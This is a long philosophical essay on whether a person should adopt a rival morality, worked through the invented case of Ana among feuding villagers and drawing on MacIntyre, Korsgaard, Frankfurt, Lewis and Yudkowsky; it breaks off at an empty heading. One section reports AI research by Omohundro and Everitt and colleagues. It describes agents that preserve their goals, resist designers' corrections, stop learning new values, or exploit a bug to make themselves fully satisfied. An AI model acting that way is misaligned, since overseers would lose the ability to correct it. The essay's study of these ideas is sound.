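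The first step is to learn the rival tradition as a second first language, and Ana has largely done this by living in the valley. She still has to avoid translating every phrase into her own language. If she translates the elders' word for honour as "reputation", she will think they kill people over gossip. Someone fluent in both languages can also notice what can be said in only one of them.

She should then look for problems that each tradition can't solve by its own standards. The elders say a return killing settles the matter. But suppose one feud has gone on for four generations, and the young men now shoot from behind walls, which every elder considers shameful. The honour morality would then have such a problem, even if nobody in the valley had ever heard of mercy. Ana's morality may have one too. It forbids her to abandon people to violence, but she can't say what a merciful person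 should do about an unrepentant murderer who lives next door in a place without courts.

MacIntyre gives a historical example of such trouble in *After Virtue* (1981). When Captain Cook's sailors asked Polynesians why men and women could not eat together, the islanders answered only that it was taboo. MacIntyre suspected that they no longer knew the reason. He thought this helped explain how King Kamehameha II could abolish the taboos in Hawaii in 1819 with so little disturbance.

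Failures like these can bring on what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis, in which people lose confidence both in their understanding of the world and in those who taught it to them. One of his examples, in a 1977 essay, is Hamlet, who comes home from university to find his father dead and his mother married to his uncle. MacIntyre says Hamlet has too many ways of making sense of this. He could be in a Norse revenge saga, at a Renaissance court, or in a Machiavellian struggle for power. Much like Ana, he can't choose between these interpretations without knowing what to treat as evidence, which itself depends on the interpretation he chooses.

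On this account, people resolve a crisis by reaching a new understanding that also explains how they could have held the old one and why it misled them. Lutz sets out three conditions from MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). The new understanding must solve the problems that caused the crisis, it must explain why the old understanding was open to that kind of failure, and both the solution and the explanation must fit the larger story that members of the tradition tell about their past.

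A foreign morality could hardly meet the last condition, because it comes out of a different past. MacIntyre therefore argues that if a rival tradition can solve the problems and explain the failure, and the home tradition can't, people in the home tradition should admit, by their own standards, that the rival is better. They would have to accept a break with their past to adopt it.

The elders might try to win Ana over by arguing that mercy works only for people who have police to do their violence for them, and that her compatriots have never noticed this because they have never had to live without police. This argument would explain fairly well why mercy fails in the valley, but it would again give Ana a reason to value revenge only as a means to mercy. To show that revenge is worth valuing for its own sake, the elders would have to find a different kind of gap in her outlook. Perhaps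 Ana has always felt that we owe something to the murdered but has never been able to say what, because mercy is about suffering and the dead don't suffer.

Critics charge that MacIntyre's method is circular or ends in relativism. If members of each tradition judge it by standards they learned from it, they can presumably go on approving of it forever, and nobody can say that one tradition is better than another. MacIntyre replies that people who set their own standards may still fail to meet them, just as a carpenter can decide what counts as a good table and still build a bad one. He adds that anyone who claimed from outside all traditions that none is better than the rest would have no standards on which to base the claim.

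This is a good reply when a tradition has run into trouble. But MacIntyre concedes that two traditions can both flourish for long periods without a serious crisis, and that neither can defeat the other during that time. If most feuds in the valley do end after one return killing, and mercy serves people well in Ana's city, she can't use his method to decide between the two moralities.

Converts can also explain their earlier mistakes fairly easily, and MacIntyre's own life is an example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began his career as a Marxist and a Protestant, wrote as an atheist in the 1960s and 1970s, and has identified as a follower of Thomas Aquinas since 1984. In 1970 he rejected his early defence of religious belief as false and dangerous. He could therefore explain what was wrong with his old view while holding another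 that he would later abandon.

MacIntyre recognized this danger. He contrasts Hamlet with the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, who discovers that she has badly misread the people around her and then takes her new view to be the truth. Hamlet learns that his next understanding might also fail. MacIntyre thought that most philosophers had, like Emma, taken their new view to be the truth.

### Reflective equilibrium

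Ana could also test some of her moral judgements against others instead of comparing whole traditions. Vavova offers a parallel with the senses in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*. We can test our eyes by relying on our ears, but if we set aside all our senses at once, we can't test any of them.

John Rawls popularised a method of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium. You begin with the moral judgements you are most confident of, leaving out any you made while upset or when you stood to gain. You then look for principles that fit them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, you give up or amend whichever seems less credible, and carry on until everything fits. In the "wide" version, you also consider relevant scientific and philosophical theories.

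Suppose Ana begins with the principle that nobody may kill except to prevent another killing. But she finds she can't condemn a neighbour who tracked down and killed his sister's murderer after ten years, when the murderer was no longer a danger to anyone. She can't keep both the principle and the judgement. She might add an exception to the principle for places without courts, or decide that her neighbour's grief had swayed her. She should be especially careful with judgements she has formed since the elders invited her to join, because she now has a home to gain by agreeing with them.

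Ana starts from her existing judgements, but she might give up any of them, including the principle about killing. If honour turned out to fit her other convictions better than mercy did, she could arrive at a foreign morality by a series of small adjustments, without needing a neutral standpoint for any of them.

Ana may have started from bad judgements. The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge* raises this objection, suggesting that evolution and culture have biased our judgements towards our own group and towards aggression under threat. If so, making those judgements coherent may leave the bias in place. The philosopher Paul Thagard has also warned that people can settle on a stable but poor set of norms. Ana and an elder could both follow the method correctly and end up with opposite moralities.

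If those are our biases, the elders should worry about them more than Ana should, since much of what the honour morality requires is loyalty to one's household and violence under threat. But an elder could deny that they are biases. To call them biases, Ana has to assume that strangers matter about as much as relatives, which is part of what she and the elders disagree about.

### Testing a new morality case by case

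Quintin Pope describes a more conservative procedure in an answer to a question about artificial intelligence on the forum LessWrong, *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*. Pope's example is a person whose values include not stealing, not killing and being nice. These values don't help her much in choosing a charity, so she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. Utilitarianism gives her a way to choose, but it also has implications for theft and killing, which her old values already covered.

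She therefore searches for cases where utilitarianism conflicts sharply with her old values. Each time she finds one, she can modify utilitarianism, restrict it to exclude such cases, or, if neither works, reject it. Pope suggests that people may refine utilitarianism this way, for example into the view that we should follow the rules that do the most good.

Pope meant this as an account of how learning systems, human or artificial, extend their values to new situations, and expected AI systems to do something similar by default. Another contributor replied that designers would have to build in moral philosophy deliberately, and that otherwise early systems would just follow a generalisation that seemed bad to us. They disagreed about what such systems will do, which doesn't settle whether people ought to treat a new morality this way.

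The procedure is appealing advice for Ana because she could accept some of the honour morality without accepting all of it. She might let it guide her on how to receive a guest or answer an insult in public, where mercy gives her little guidance, and refuse it on killing. But the elders asked her to adopt their morality, and she would be adopting only the parts her own values already allow. If she edited the honour morality until it never conflicted with mercy, it would no longer be a foreign morality. The person choosing a charity has less of this problem because she wanted help with a question her values had left open, while Ana's values already include an answer about revenge.

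### Reform only from within

C. S. Lewis proposed a stricter rule in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that cultures throughout the world have recognised the same objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and that all worthwhile moral reform comes from within it. One of his examples was the step from the Confucian rule that we should not treat others as we would not want to be treated to the Christian rule that we should treat them as we would want to be treated. Someone who accepts the older rule can see the newer one as an extension of it. But Lewis thought people could accept Nietzsche's morality only by dismissing traditional morality as a mistake, and that this would leave them with no grounds for any value judgement.

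Joe Carlsmith, who discusses Lewis in a series of essays about AI and the control of future values, finds it unclear what "within" means here. Lewis may have meant only that moral arguments must give some provisional authority to our moral intuitions, which anyone who uses reflective equilibrium already accepts. But at times Lewis seems to have meant that traditional morality as a whole has absolute authority, and that only people who have grasped its spirit may alter it. To grasp it, they must have acquired the right habits and feelings in childhood, before they were old enough to reason about them.

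Carlsmith thinks the book is often philosophically sloppy. Lewis collected quotations from many cultures in an appendix, but Carlsmith notes that they only illustrate the moral agreement Lewis claimed and don't establish it. Carlsmith also says Lewis is unwilling to face the possibility that no objective moral law exists. If none does, it is hard to see why traditional morality should have absolute authority over Ana's reasoning. Carlsmith has argued against moral realism, but agrees that if such a law exists, losing sight of it would be a grave mistake.

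Even if Lewis was right about the Tao, the strict rule doesn't help Ana much. His list of its contents includes both mercy and duties to kin and ancestors, so she and the elders could each claim to speak from within it. The elders learned as children to be ashamed of an unavenged death, just as she learned to pity the victim of revenge. Each side could tell the other that it lacked the upbringing to judge. To find out who was right, Ana would need some other way to tell which feelings were correct.

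### A veto or a first word

On the strict reading of Lewis, traditional morality, which he calls the Tao, has an absolute veto over any reform that doesn't come from within it. Ana's existing values share in that veto only as far as they belong to the Tao. If she had grown up prizing cruelty, Lewis would have used the Tao to argue against her.

MacIntyre's method gives existing values a veto that can be overridden. Ana should keep her morality unless it fails by its own standards and a rival can both solve the problem and explain the failure. If she followed Pope's procedure as advice, she would use her existing values to decide whether she had resolved each conflict, so they would have something closer to an absolute veto on matters where they are already firm, such as killing.

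In reflective equilibrium, Ana's existing values determine where she starts and what she at first counts as a reason, but she may eventually reject any of them. Because there is no neutral ground, she has to use some of her values to judge the honour morality, but that doesn't seem to show that she should keep them. To defend a veto, she would need a further argument, perhaps that she has examined her commitment to mercy and still approves of it.

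## Reflective endorsement and why values tend to approve of themselves

Suppose Ana spends a week thinking about her commitment to mercy. She knows she learned it from a grandmother who hid deserters during a war, and that she has lost two friendships and a good job because of it. She thinks about where it is likely to lead her, and at the end of the week she still approves of it. This is reflective endorsement, which means approving of one's values after examining them, their sources and what they lead to. Many philosophers think values that survive such an examination have an authority that habits and moods lack. If they are right, Ana's endorsement may justify letting her commitment to mercy veto a foreign morality.

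But an elder could spend the same week thinking about honour and come back just as satisfied.

### Korsgaard's test

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, asks what justifies morality's demands on us. People usually ask this when the demands are hard, and a bad answer can destroy their commitment. The satirist Bernard Mandeville wrote that politicians invented virtue to keep people in line. Korsgaard thinks this might be a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, but that nobody who believed it would give up what they most want for those practices. So one way to test a morality is to learn why we have it and see whether we still want to live by it.

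Korsgaard finds a version of this test in Hume, who asked what happens when people use a faculty of the mind to judge itself. He thought that people grow less and less confident in their reasoning when they reason about how reliable it is, but that they approve of their moral sense, which he traced to sympathy, when they use it to judge itself.

We approve of a moral sense that favours benevolence and would deplore one that favoured malice, but this is trivial if we use the benevolent one to judge. Hume's predecessor Francis Hutcheson considered this objection and replied that we can also judge our moral sense by self-interest, or by our concern for other people. He denied that we could step outside all of these points of view and still ask whether something is good.

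Self-interest provides a less trivial check, and Hume thought morality would pass it, because people who care about others tend to be happier. But this check doesn't help Ana much. It supports mercy in her city, where merciful people are well liked and sleep soundly, but honour in the valley, where a man who ignores an insult soon finds that nobody will lend him a mule or marry his children.

Korsgaard thinks people apply the test whenever they deliberate, not only when they do philosophy. Other animals act on their desires, but we can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. If Ana wants to slap a man who has mocked her host, she can notice the desire and ask whether she should act on it. For Korsgaard, calling the desire a reason means it has survived this questioning.

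To answer the question, Ana needs some idea of who she is. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity, a description under which you value yourself and find your life worth living. You might be somebody's friend, a member of a religion or a citizen of a country. Your reasons express these identities, and your obligations come from what the identities forbid. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they mean that they could no longer see themselves under a description they need. Korsgaard thinks the obligation not to do the act is unconditional for someone who would rather die than lose that part of her identity.

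This could explain how Ana's mercy has authority over her decision as well as influence on it. Reflection can't force us to do anything, but when we ignore its conclusions we punish ourselves with guilt and regret. Korsgaard takes this to show that we recognise reflection's right to govern us.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought she exaggerated the threat to identity. In a passage quoted by the blogger Matthew Wang Downing, Cohen writes that he could give nothing to distant dying people and remain entirely himself, though he wouldn't feel very good about it. He says he might lose his grip on himself if he suddenly became very generous. If Cohen is right, a veto based on practical identity protects only some of Ana's existing values. It could protect her refusal to kill, if she couldn't live with having killed someone, but probably not her dislike of harsh words.

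### Which desires are Ana's own

After two years in the valley, Ana gets angry at insults much as her neighbours do. She needs to know whether this anger is one of her own values before she can consult them.

In a 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. One addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him, and if he takes the drug, he can sensibly say that he did so against his will. Another addict is content to act on his craving. Frankfurt thought that we identify with a desire when we want it to be the one that moves us. He called someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him a "wanton".

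On this account, mercy is Ana's own because she wants it to guide what she does. Her anger at insults is more like the first addict's craving. If she came to want that anger to move her to act, it would be hers too.

Korsgaard says her view is close to Frankfurt's, but she doubts that a person could be a wanton, because someone who always acts on the desire of the moment must be treating that desire as a reason, and so has a principle.

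Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire. If Ana's anger doesn't represent her just because she feels it, it is unclear why her wish to be rid of it should. She could appeal to a further wish to have that wish, but the same question would arise about it. Frankfurt later answered that the series can stop when a person is satisfied with her desires, meaning she has no tendency to want them changed.

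This may be a good account of what makes a desire someone's own. It is a weaker account of what gives that desire authority, because people can be satisfied with their values either after thinking hard about them or because they have never met a reason to doubt them. An elder who has never left the valley might be more satisfied with honour than Ana is with mercy.

### The Mafioso and Caligula

Cohen's best-known objection appears in his commentary in Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the book version of her lectures. He imagines an idealised Mafioso who sees no reason to relieve suffering just because it is suffering, or to keep a promise just because he made it. The Mafioso lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous, he is tempted to run away, but he steels himself because he couldn't live with himself if he fled. He seems to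 do everything Korsgaard asks for. He steps back from his impulse, rejects it in light of who he is, and does what he takes to be his duty.

Ana's neighbours are kinder than the Mafioso, but their case is similar. An even closer case in Korsgaard's lectures is that of a knight who believes he will be dishonoured unless he duels a man who has insulted him. Korsgaard grants that he may be right. If his identity is his position in a small social world, refusing to fight could damage it in the way he fears. People who think of themselves as souls in the eyes of God fear sin in a similar way. She thinks our idea of moral wrongness belongs to a world in which people define themselves by their relation to humanity.

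An even harder case is the ideally coherent Caligula, whom Allan Gibbard introduced in a discussion of Korsgaard. He wants above all to make other people suffer, he has no false beliefs, and his values fit together perfectly. However long he reflects, he will find nothing in himself that counts against torture. Sharon Street holds that a person's reasons depend on the values he starts from, and in 2009 she accepted that this Caligula would have most reason to torture people. Part of her defence, as summarised in a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), is to set aside our intuitions about moral reasons, because moral reasons may differ from reasons overall. Someone who accepted this could call Caligula's conduct wicked while denying that he had made any mistake about what to do.

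Korsgaard replied to Cohen that the Mafioso has not reflected far enough. She accepted that his code gives him real obligations, but argued that he has a deeper one to give up being a Mafioso. The argument comes from her lectures. He can't act without reasons, and he gets his reasons from his practical identity. If he asks why he should live up to this identity, he will find that he needs some practical identity because he is human, a reflective animal that can't act without one. So in treating his code as important, he is also treating his own humanity as important. Korsgaard then argues that he must value other people's humanity as well.

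The last step is the difficult one, because Korsgaard concedes that consistency requires the Mafioso to admit only that his victim's humanity matters to the victim. She therefore argues that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me and will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. If you torment me and I ask how you would like it if someone did that to you, you will realise that you would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. You then have to admit that you are obliged to stop too.

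Suppose Ana puts this question to an elder who is loading his rifle. He understands her, and says that he would hate it if someone killed his son, that he would take revenge, and that he expects any decent enemy to feel the same about him. He isn't making an exception for himself, since he thinks one rule binds both households. Korsgaard would have to show that his resentment commits him to thinking the killing is forbidden, and not only that someone must avenge it.

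The paper *Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard by attributing the Mafioso's verdict to inadequate reflection. It also rejects David Velleman's view that her theory makes concessions an orthodox Kantian would not.

For Ana, a lot depends on what counts as adequate reflection. If it means reflecting carefully and honestly, an elder can presumably do that and still endorse honour. If it means reflecting until one values everybody's humanity, mercy may well be better supported than honour, but the support comes from the argument about humanity, and Ana's endorsement adds little. That argument would apply to the elders whatever they endorsed. Korsgaard also says that an identity's obligations survive the discovery of a more fundamental identity, and that the more fundamental obligations need not always win. An elder who came to value all human beings might still owe his dead brother something.

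### The argument for refusing

Ana could defend a veto without claiming that her endorsement shows mercy to be correct. The best argument of this kind has three premises:

1. Adopting a morality is a choice, and Ana should assess it as she would any other choice.
2. The only standards she can use to assess it are her present ones.
3. Her present standards will usually rank a future in which they guide her above a future in which other standards do.

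So Ana should refuse.

The third premise rests on everyday reasoning. If you want someone to look after your garden while you are away, you ask a neighbour who likes plants. Similarly, Ana's future self will make her later decisions, so if Ana wants those decisions to be merciful, she has good reason to want that future self to care about mercy.

To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose we could count how much mercy and how much honour there would be in the rest of Ana's life.

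| | Mercy | Honour |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps her values | 8 | 2 |
| Ana converts | 3 | 9 |

Ana should keep her values if she judges by mercy, because 8 is more than 3, but convert if she judges by honour, because 9 is more than 2. Each morality passes when its own adherents judge it, so passing can't show which is better. Adding up the rows wouldn't show this either, since mercy and honour have no common unit.

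However, the argument for refusing depends on mercy being what Ana has to decide with, not on mercy being better. She can admit that she would have chosen the opposite if she had grown up in the valley and still have no reason to choose it now.

But everybody else can use the argument too. It implies that an elder considering a move to Ana's city should refuse to become merciful. If someone offered the coherent Caligula a cure for his cruelty, he should turn it down, because there would be less torture afterwards. It wouldn't help to ask what he would want if he were better informed, because he has no false beliefs and his values already fit together. Anyone who thinks he should take the cure has to reject part of the argument.

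The first premise covers fewer changes than it seems to, because Ana never chose many of the changes she has undergone. She picked up her neighbours' anger by living among them, and she can assess only the changes that are still up to her. Agnes Callard argues that people can act for the sake of values they only partly grasp, which challenges the second premise. But even if Ana's present standards are the only ones she has, they may not always support keeping them.

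### Scoring the future by present or later values

Artificial intelligence researchers have studied the third premise most precisely, because a sufficiently capable machine might be able to rewrite its own goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that such a machine would usually try to preserve its goals, since it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and looked for cases where it fails.

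At each step in Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses an act and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every situation a score between 0 and 1. To compare plans, the agent adds up the scores it expects at all future steps, multiplying each score by a number γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Everitt and colleagues describe three kinds of agent that calculate this sum differently.

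A "hedonistic" agent scores each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. It does best by adopting a function that gives 1 to everything. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9, which is the highest total possible. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. It can type a particular command that makes it fully satisfied with any position, so it no longer has any reason to play well.

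A "realistic" agent judges the whole future by its present utility function, but predicts that its later versions will act on whatever utility functions they have then. A realistic chess program would not use a bug that let it become satisfied with any position, because it would then win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with a plan that is optimal by its original utility function, every later version it actually becomes will also act optimally by that function. The agent may still rewrite itself, but only in ways that are harmless by its original standards.

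An "ignorant" agent also uses its current utility function, but it assumes that its later versions will act as it would. It is indifferent to changes in its goals because it doesn't foresee their effects, so it may damage itself by accident.

Ana could reason in any of these ways. If she is realistic, she compares 8 units of mercy with 3 and goes home. If she is ignorant, she assumes she will be just as merciful after the oath, so both options come to 8 and she sees no harm in swearing. People seem to make this mistake often, for example when they join a firm whose methods they dislike and feel sure the work won't change them.

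If Ana is hedonistic and ignores the problem of comparing units, she gives keeping her values an 8 by the standard of mercy and converting a 9 by the standard of honour, so she converts. But if 10 is the highest score any outlook can give, the same method implies that she should instead adopt an outlook that gives 10 to whatever happens. This makes the method look like a poor way to choose a morality and strengthens the case for judging by present standards.

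This result is easy to overrate. Everitt and colleagues measure how well an agent performs by its original utility function, and they acknowledge that realistic agents do well by this measure almost by definition. They also assume that the original function captures what the designers want. If it doesn't, a realistic agent will resist the designers' attempts to correct it. It may also rewrite itself to stop learning new values or stop exploring, if it expects learning or exploring to lower its score. A perfectly realistic Ana might have left the valley after the first winter, before she understood anything that could change her mind.

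### When present values favour a change

The proof about realistic agents relies on two assumptions that often fail for people. The first is that the world responds only to what an agent does, never to a change in its utility function itself. The second is that the agent doesn't care which utility function it has. Without these assumptions, an agent may have good reasons, by its present standards, to change those standards.

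Suppose the elders promise that if Ana converts, they will exempt boys under sixteen from every feud. If this is worth 6 units of mercy, converting now yields 3 + 6 = 9, more than the 8 she gets from keeping her values. Valuing mercy then gives her a reason to stop being merciful. She would adopt honour as a means, but would then value it for its own sake.

The elders have to be able to tell whether Ana has really changed. If they judge only by her oath, she can say the words, save the boys and remain as merciful as before, for a total of 8 + 6 = 14. She would have to deceive people who trust her, which her existing values may well forbid.

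Ana might also refuse the offer because she doesn't see mercy as something to maximize. Many people who think killing is wrong would not kill one person to prevent two other killings. If her commitment is of this kind, she may think she has to be merciful herself, even if giving up that commitment would produce more mercy overall. So the offer changes the verdict only if adding up units fairly represents what she cares about.

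Some values do badly by standards that their own holders accept. Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose client left his money to medical research. The lawyer finds a later will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily destroy the later will, although she would hate herself for it. But she has read Hume, and she believes that people disapprove of injustice because unjust acts generally damage the system of justice. Destroying the will would stay secret and do no damage, so her disapproval seems groundless to her, and she would get rid of it if she could.

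Ana might similarly notice that she pities only people whose pain she can see, and that she has never done anything for the prisoners in her own city. She could decide that what she called mercy was mostly squeamishness. But she would be judging it by a better idea of mercy, and would probably try to live up to that idea. Finding a fault in her present values doesn't by itself give her a reason to adopt her neighbours'.

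People can also wish they had different values. Ana may admire how her neighbours stand by each other and wish she were someone who would risk her life for her household. If being such a person matters more to her than the 5 units of mercy she would lose by converting, her existing values favour converting, so there is no veto to overcome.

She should check what she is wishing for, though. Frankfurt described a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, but doesn't want to act on it. Ana may want to feel the pull of revenge for a similar reason. If so, she wants to entertain the honour morality more fully, not to adopt it.

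A morality can also give its followers reasons not to let it settle everything. In *The Modesty of the Moral Point of View* (2015), Karl Schafer considers methods of evaluation that assign a value to every possibility, including the possibility that you trust the method itself. A method is modest if it assigns a higher value to your trusting some other method than to your trusting it, and immodest otherwise. Schafer adapted the idea from David Lewis, who had applied it to methods of predicting the future from the past.

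Schafer thinks many attractive moralities are modest. If you judge everything by its overall consequences, you will probably find that people who think only about consequences make poor friends, and that the world goes better if they give some weight to their own projects and to the people they love. Hume's moral sense leads to a similar conclusion, since we approve more of someone with a healthy mixture of private, public and moral concerns than of Cato, the Roman statesman, who subjected his whole personal life to his idea of virtue.

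Such a morality need not undermine itself. Schafer distinguishes a modest morality from a self-effacing one, which people ought not to believe by its own standards. A modest morality can be true, and its followers can believe it and act on it, as long as they don't let moral reasons override all others. It is commonly assumed that a standpoint needs its own approval to have authority, an assumption Schafer traces to Korsgaard. He thinks this is reasonable for a complete account of how to decide, but not for an account of one important kind of reason.

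Ana's mercy may be modest in this way. Judging by mercy, she might give 8 to a life in which she trusts mercy alone and 9 to one in which she also gives weight to friendship and her own happiness, because people who live for mercy alone tend to burn out. She would then have no reason to reject a custom merely because it is somewhat less merciful. She could join her hosts in snubbing a man who had cheated them, even if it hurt him. But her morality can leave room for friendship without leaving room for killing, so its modesty gives her no reason to take the oath.

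### The Gandhi pill

So far the elders have offered Ana a whole morality at once, and she can compare her life before adopting it with her life after. In reality she would more likely change a little at a time.

The blogger Scott Alexander described the danger in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. But he might accept a million dollars to take one that made him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder, because he could do a great deal of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. If you then repeat the offer, he has even less reason to refuse, because he is now slightly less reluctant to murder. If this continues, he may approve of every pill and end up as a murderer.

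Suppose that Ana's neighbours never mention an oath and only ask her for favours. Each favour gains her 3 units of friendship (an invented figure) and requires her to give up some mercy. She values each unit of friendship equally throughout, but she cares less about mercy after each favour, so she gives less weight to the next loss of it.

| Favour | Mercy lost | Weight she then gives mercy | Loss as she counts it | Friendship gained |
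|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attending a vigil where people curse the other household | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Carrying messages for a household in a feud | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Hiding a man who has killed | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Taking her own turn to kill | 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3 |

Each time, Ana counts the loss as less than 3, so she agrees. By her original values, she has given up 19 units of mercy for 12 of friendship, a net loss of 7. At the time of the vigil, Ana would have been indifferent about whether to carry the messages and would have refused to do anything worse.

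If the veto belongs to the values Ana holds when she makes each decision, she never had a reason to use it, because those values approved every favour. To protect the values she started with, she has to look further ahead. A realistic Ana would foresee where the vigil leads, compare a loss of 7 with no loss, and stay at home.

Ana could still go to the vigil if she were sure she would stop there. Alexander suggests choosing a line in advance and making it hard to cross. Ana might tell everyone in the valley that she will never carry messages for a feud, so that she would lose face if she did. But this gives her earlier values authority over her later ones, and by the time somebody asks her to hide a killer, she may think she made the promise only because she was new and timid.

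She might be right, because people can also improve through small steps that, taken together, they would have rejected at the start. A boy in the valley might begin by sharing his lunch with a boy from the enemy household and, years later, let his brother's killer go. If someone had told him on the first day that it would end this way, he would not have shared the lunch.

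## What if the foreign morality is right?

Suppose a dead man's brother does owe him revenge, whatever anyone in the valley or in Ana's city thinks. Ana's commitment to mercy would then be a mistake, however carefully she had examined it. Even if she somehow found this out, it isn't obvious that she would have to take the oath.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, thought people in this position should be slow to obey. He had once suggested some horrible interview questions for people who wanted to work on safe AI, including whether they would kill babies if it was inherently the right thing to do. In *The Moral Void* (2008), he similarly asked anyone who believes morality is built into the universe to suppose they could read it on a stone tablet, and that the words on the tablet were "Pain Is Good".

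### The stone tablet

Yudkowsky argued mostly by asking questions, but his reasoning seems to go like this:

1. If morality doesn't depend on what human beings care about, it could turn out to require something horrible.
2. If you read the tablet and it required something horrible, you would still care about the people you were supposed to hurt, and you would wish it said something else.
3. Obeying the tablet would be your own decision, so you would need a reason to obey.
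4. The fact that the tablet says so is not a good enough reason.
5. So you should do what you wish the tablet had said.

To support the second step, Yudkowsky points out that you would probably pull a child off a train track even if you had no moral justification for it, but you wouldn't go on serving "the global trend of the universe" if you stopped believing that doing so was moral. So some of what people care about doesn't depend on their theory of morality.

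Yudkowsky develops the third step in *Is Morality Given?* (2008), a dialogue between Subhan, who thinks morality is a kind of preference, and Obert, who thinks it isn't. He says neither character speaks for him. Subhan starts with the familiar objection that people who say they were only following God's orders still decided to follow them. He then applies the same objection to morality, arguing that someone who obeys a moral law from beyond humanity has also decided to obey it, and that we can ask why.

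Many realists would reject the first step. They think the basic truths of morality could not have been different, just as five and seven could not have made thirteen. On this view, if a tablet is inscribed "Pain Is Good", the inscription is false, and there is no need to decide whether to obey a morality that requires horrors. But these realists can still be wrong about what the basic truths are. Ana may think they include mercy and then discover that they include revenge, which she would find as unwelcome as the tablet.

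The fourth step depends on what we mean when we ask why anyone should listen to the tablet. If we want a moral reason, there is one, because we have supposed that the tablet is morally right. If we want a motive, there may be none, but a man who doesn't want to pay his debts still owes them. One reader who commented on the essay took the first view. He wrote that if the tablet were right, he would call his intuition wrong, and that he couldn't write his own tablet because a psychopath could do the same.

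The argument is more convincing when the tablet offers no justification. In the dialogue, Subhan asks how a morality that we could never see any reason to accept would differ from a tablet that just says "Thou Shalt Murder". But the elders can tell Ana what the living owe the dead, and she can find this more or less persuasive. So even if Yudkowsky is right, he gives Ana a reason to refuse a bare command, but not to ignore the elders' argument.

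### The slaveholder's version

Suppose an abolitionist tells a slaveholder that slavery is wrong whatever he thinks of it. The slaveholder could reply that he sees no reason to listen to an external morality that tells him to free his slaves. If we ask what he wishes the tablet said, he will answer that he may keep his slaves. According to the fifth step, he should then keep them.

Another reader of *The Moral Void* called its argument "incredibly dangerous" for a similar reason. People can use it to dismiss any moral argument whose conclusion they dislike, wherever the argument comes from.

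This is a version of the argument from moral error. If existing values had an absolute veto, the slaveholder would have been right to reject abolition. He was wrong, so existing values don't have an absolute veto. Obert makes a related point in *Is Morality Given?* by imagining a pill that makes him want to murder people. The pill might also change what he believes is right, but murder would still be wrong. Subhan complains that Obert is rejecting a theory because he dislikes its consequences. This seems unfair. We are more confident that slavery was wrong than of any theory of what morality is, so we have good reason to doubt a theory that implies slavery was right for slaveholders.

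In *Could Anything Be Right?* (2008), Yudkowsky gives a partial answer. He treats our existing moral intuitions as a starting point that we may later find grounds to criticise. The slaveholder's intuitions probably include pity for a child taken from its mother. He may ignore this pity only because he falsely believes that enslaved people soon get over such things. The abolitionist can correct that belief and appeal to the pity the slaveholder already has. If the slaveholder refuses to listen, he is ignoring his own values, so he can't use them to justify his refusal.

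But this answer works only for slaveholders who already have something the abolitionist can appeal to. In the dialogue, Subhan imagines a species of Space Cannibals who enjoy killing, keep order partly through contracts for vengeance, and would never break an oath. No fact or argument could persuade them that murder is wrong. Obert says they are mistaken and guesses that they have "a bad axiom". Subhan asks how Obert knows that humans aren't the ones with the bad axiom.

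So the argument from moral error also gives Ana reason to doubt her own values, because if the slaveholder's values can be wrong without his noticing, hers can be too.

### Abraham and the voice

Immanuel Kant had a different reason for not obeying at once. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that we shouldn't derive morality from examples, because we need moral principles to decide which examples are worth following. He applied this even to Jesus, "the Holy One of the gospel" in the translation that Quotewise reproduces. He said we can call Jesus holy only after comparing him with our own standard of perfect goodness. A Christian who follows Jesus because Jesus is good must therefore already have some idea of goodness.

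In *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), Kant applied this to Abraham, whom God commands in the Book of Genesis to sacrifice his son Isaac. Kant thought Abraham should have told the voice that he was quite certain he ought not to kill his good son, but was not, and never could be, certain that the voice was God's. Kant had made a similar point about an inquisitor who condemns a man to death for his beliefs. The inquisitor can be sure that it is wrong to kill someone for his faith, but his evidence that God wants it done comes from old documents, and the people who wrote and interpreted them may have made a mistake.

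Yudkowsky lets us assume that the tablet is genuine and asks why we should obey it. Kant's Abraham refuses because he doubts that God is speaking, not because he claims a right to disobey God. Ana could answer the elders the same way, by saying she is surer that killing a man for his cousin's crime is wrong than that the elders know better. She wouldn't have to say that she would reject revenge even if it were right.

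However, an elder could say the same to her. He might be quite certain that he must avenge his brother, but much less certain that a foreigner who talks about mercy understands what she is asking. Kant thought that our certainty about killing comes from reason, which everybody shares, and not from upbringing. If he was right, Ana's certainty is better grounded than the elder's. But comparing how certain they feel won't show them whose certainty comes from reason.

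### Joshua and General Lin

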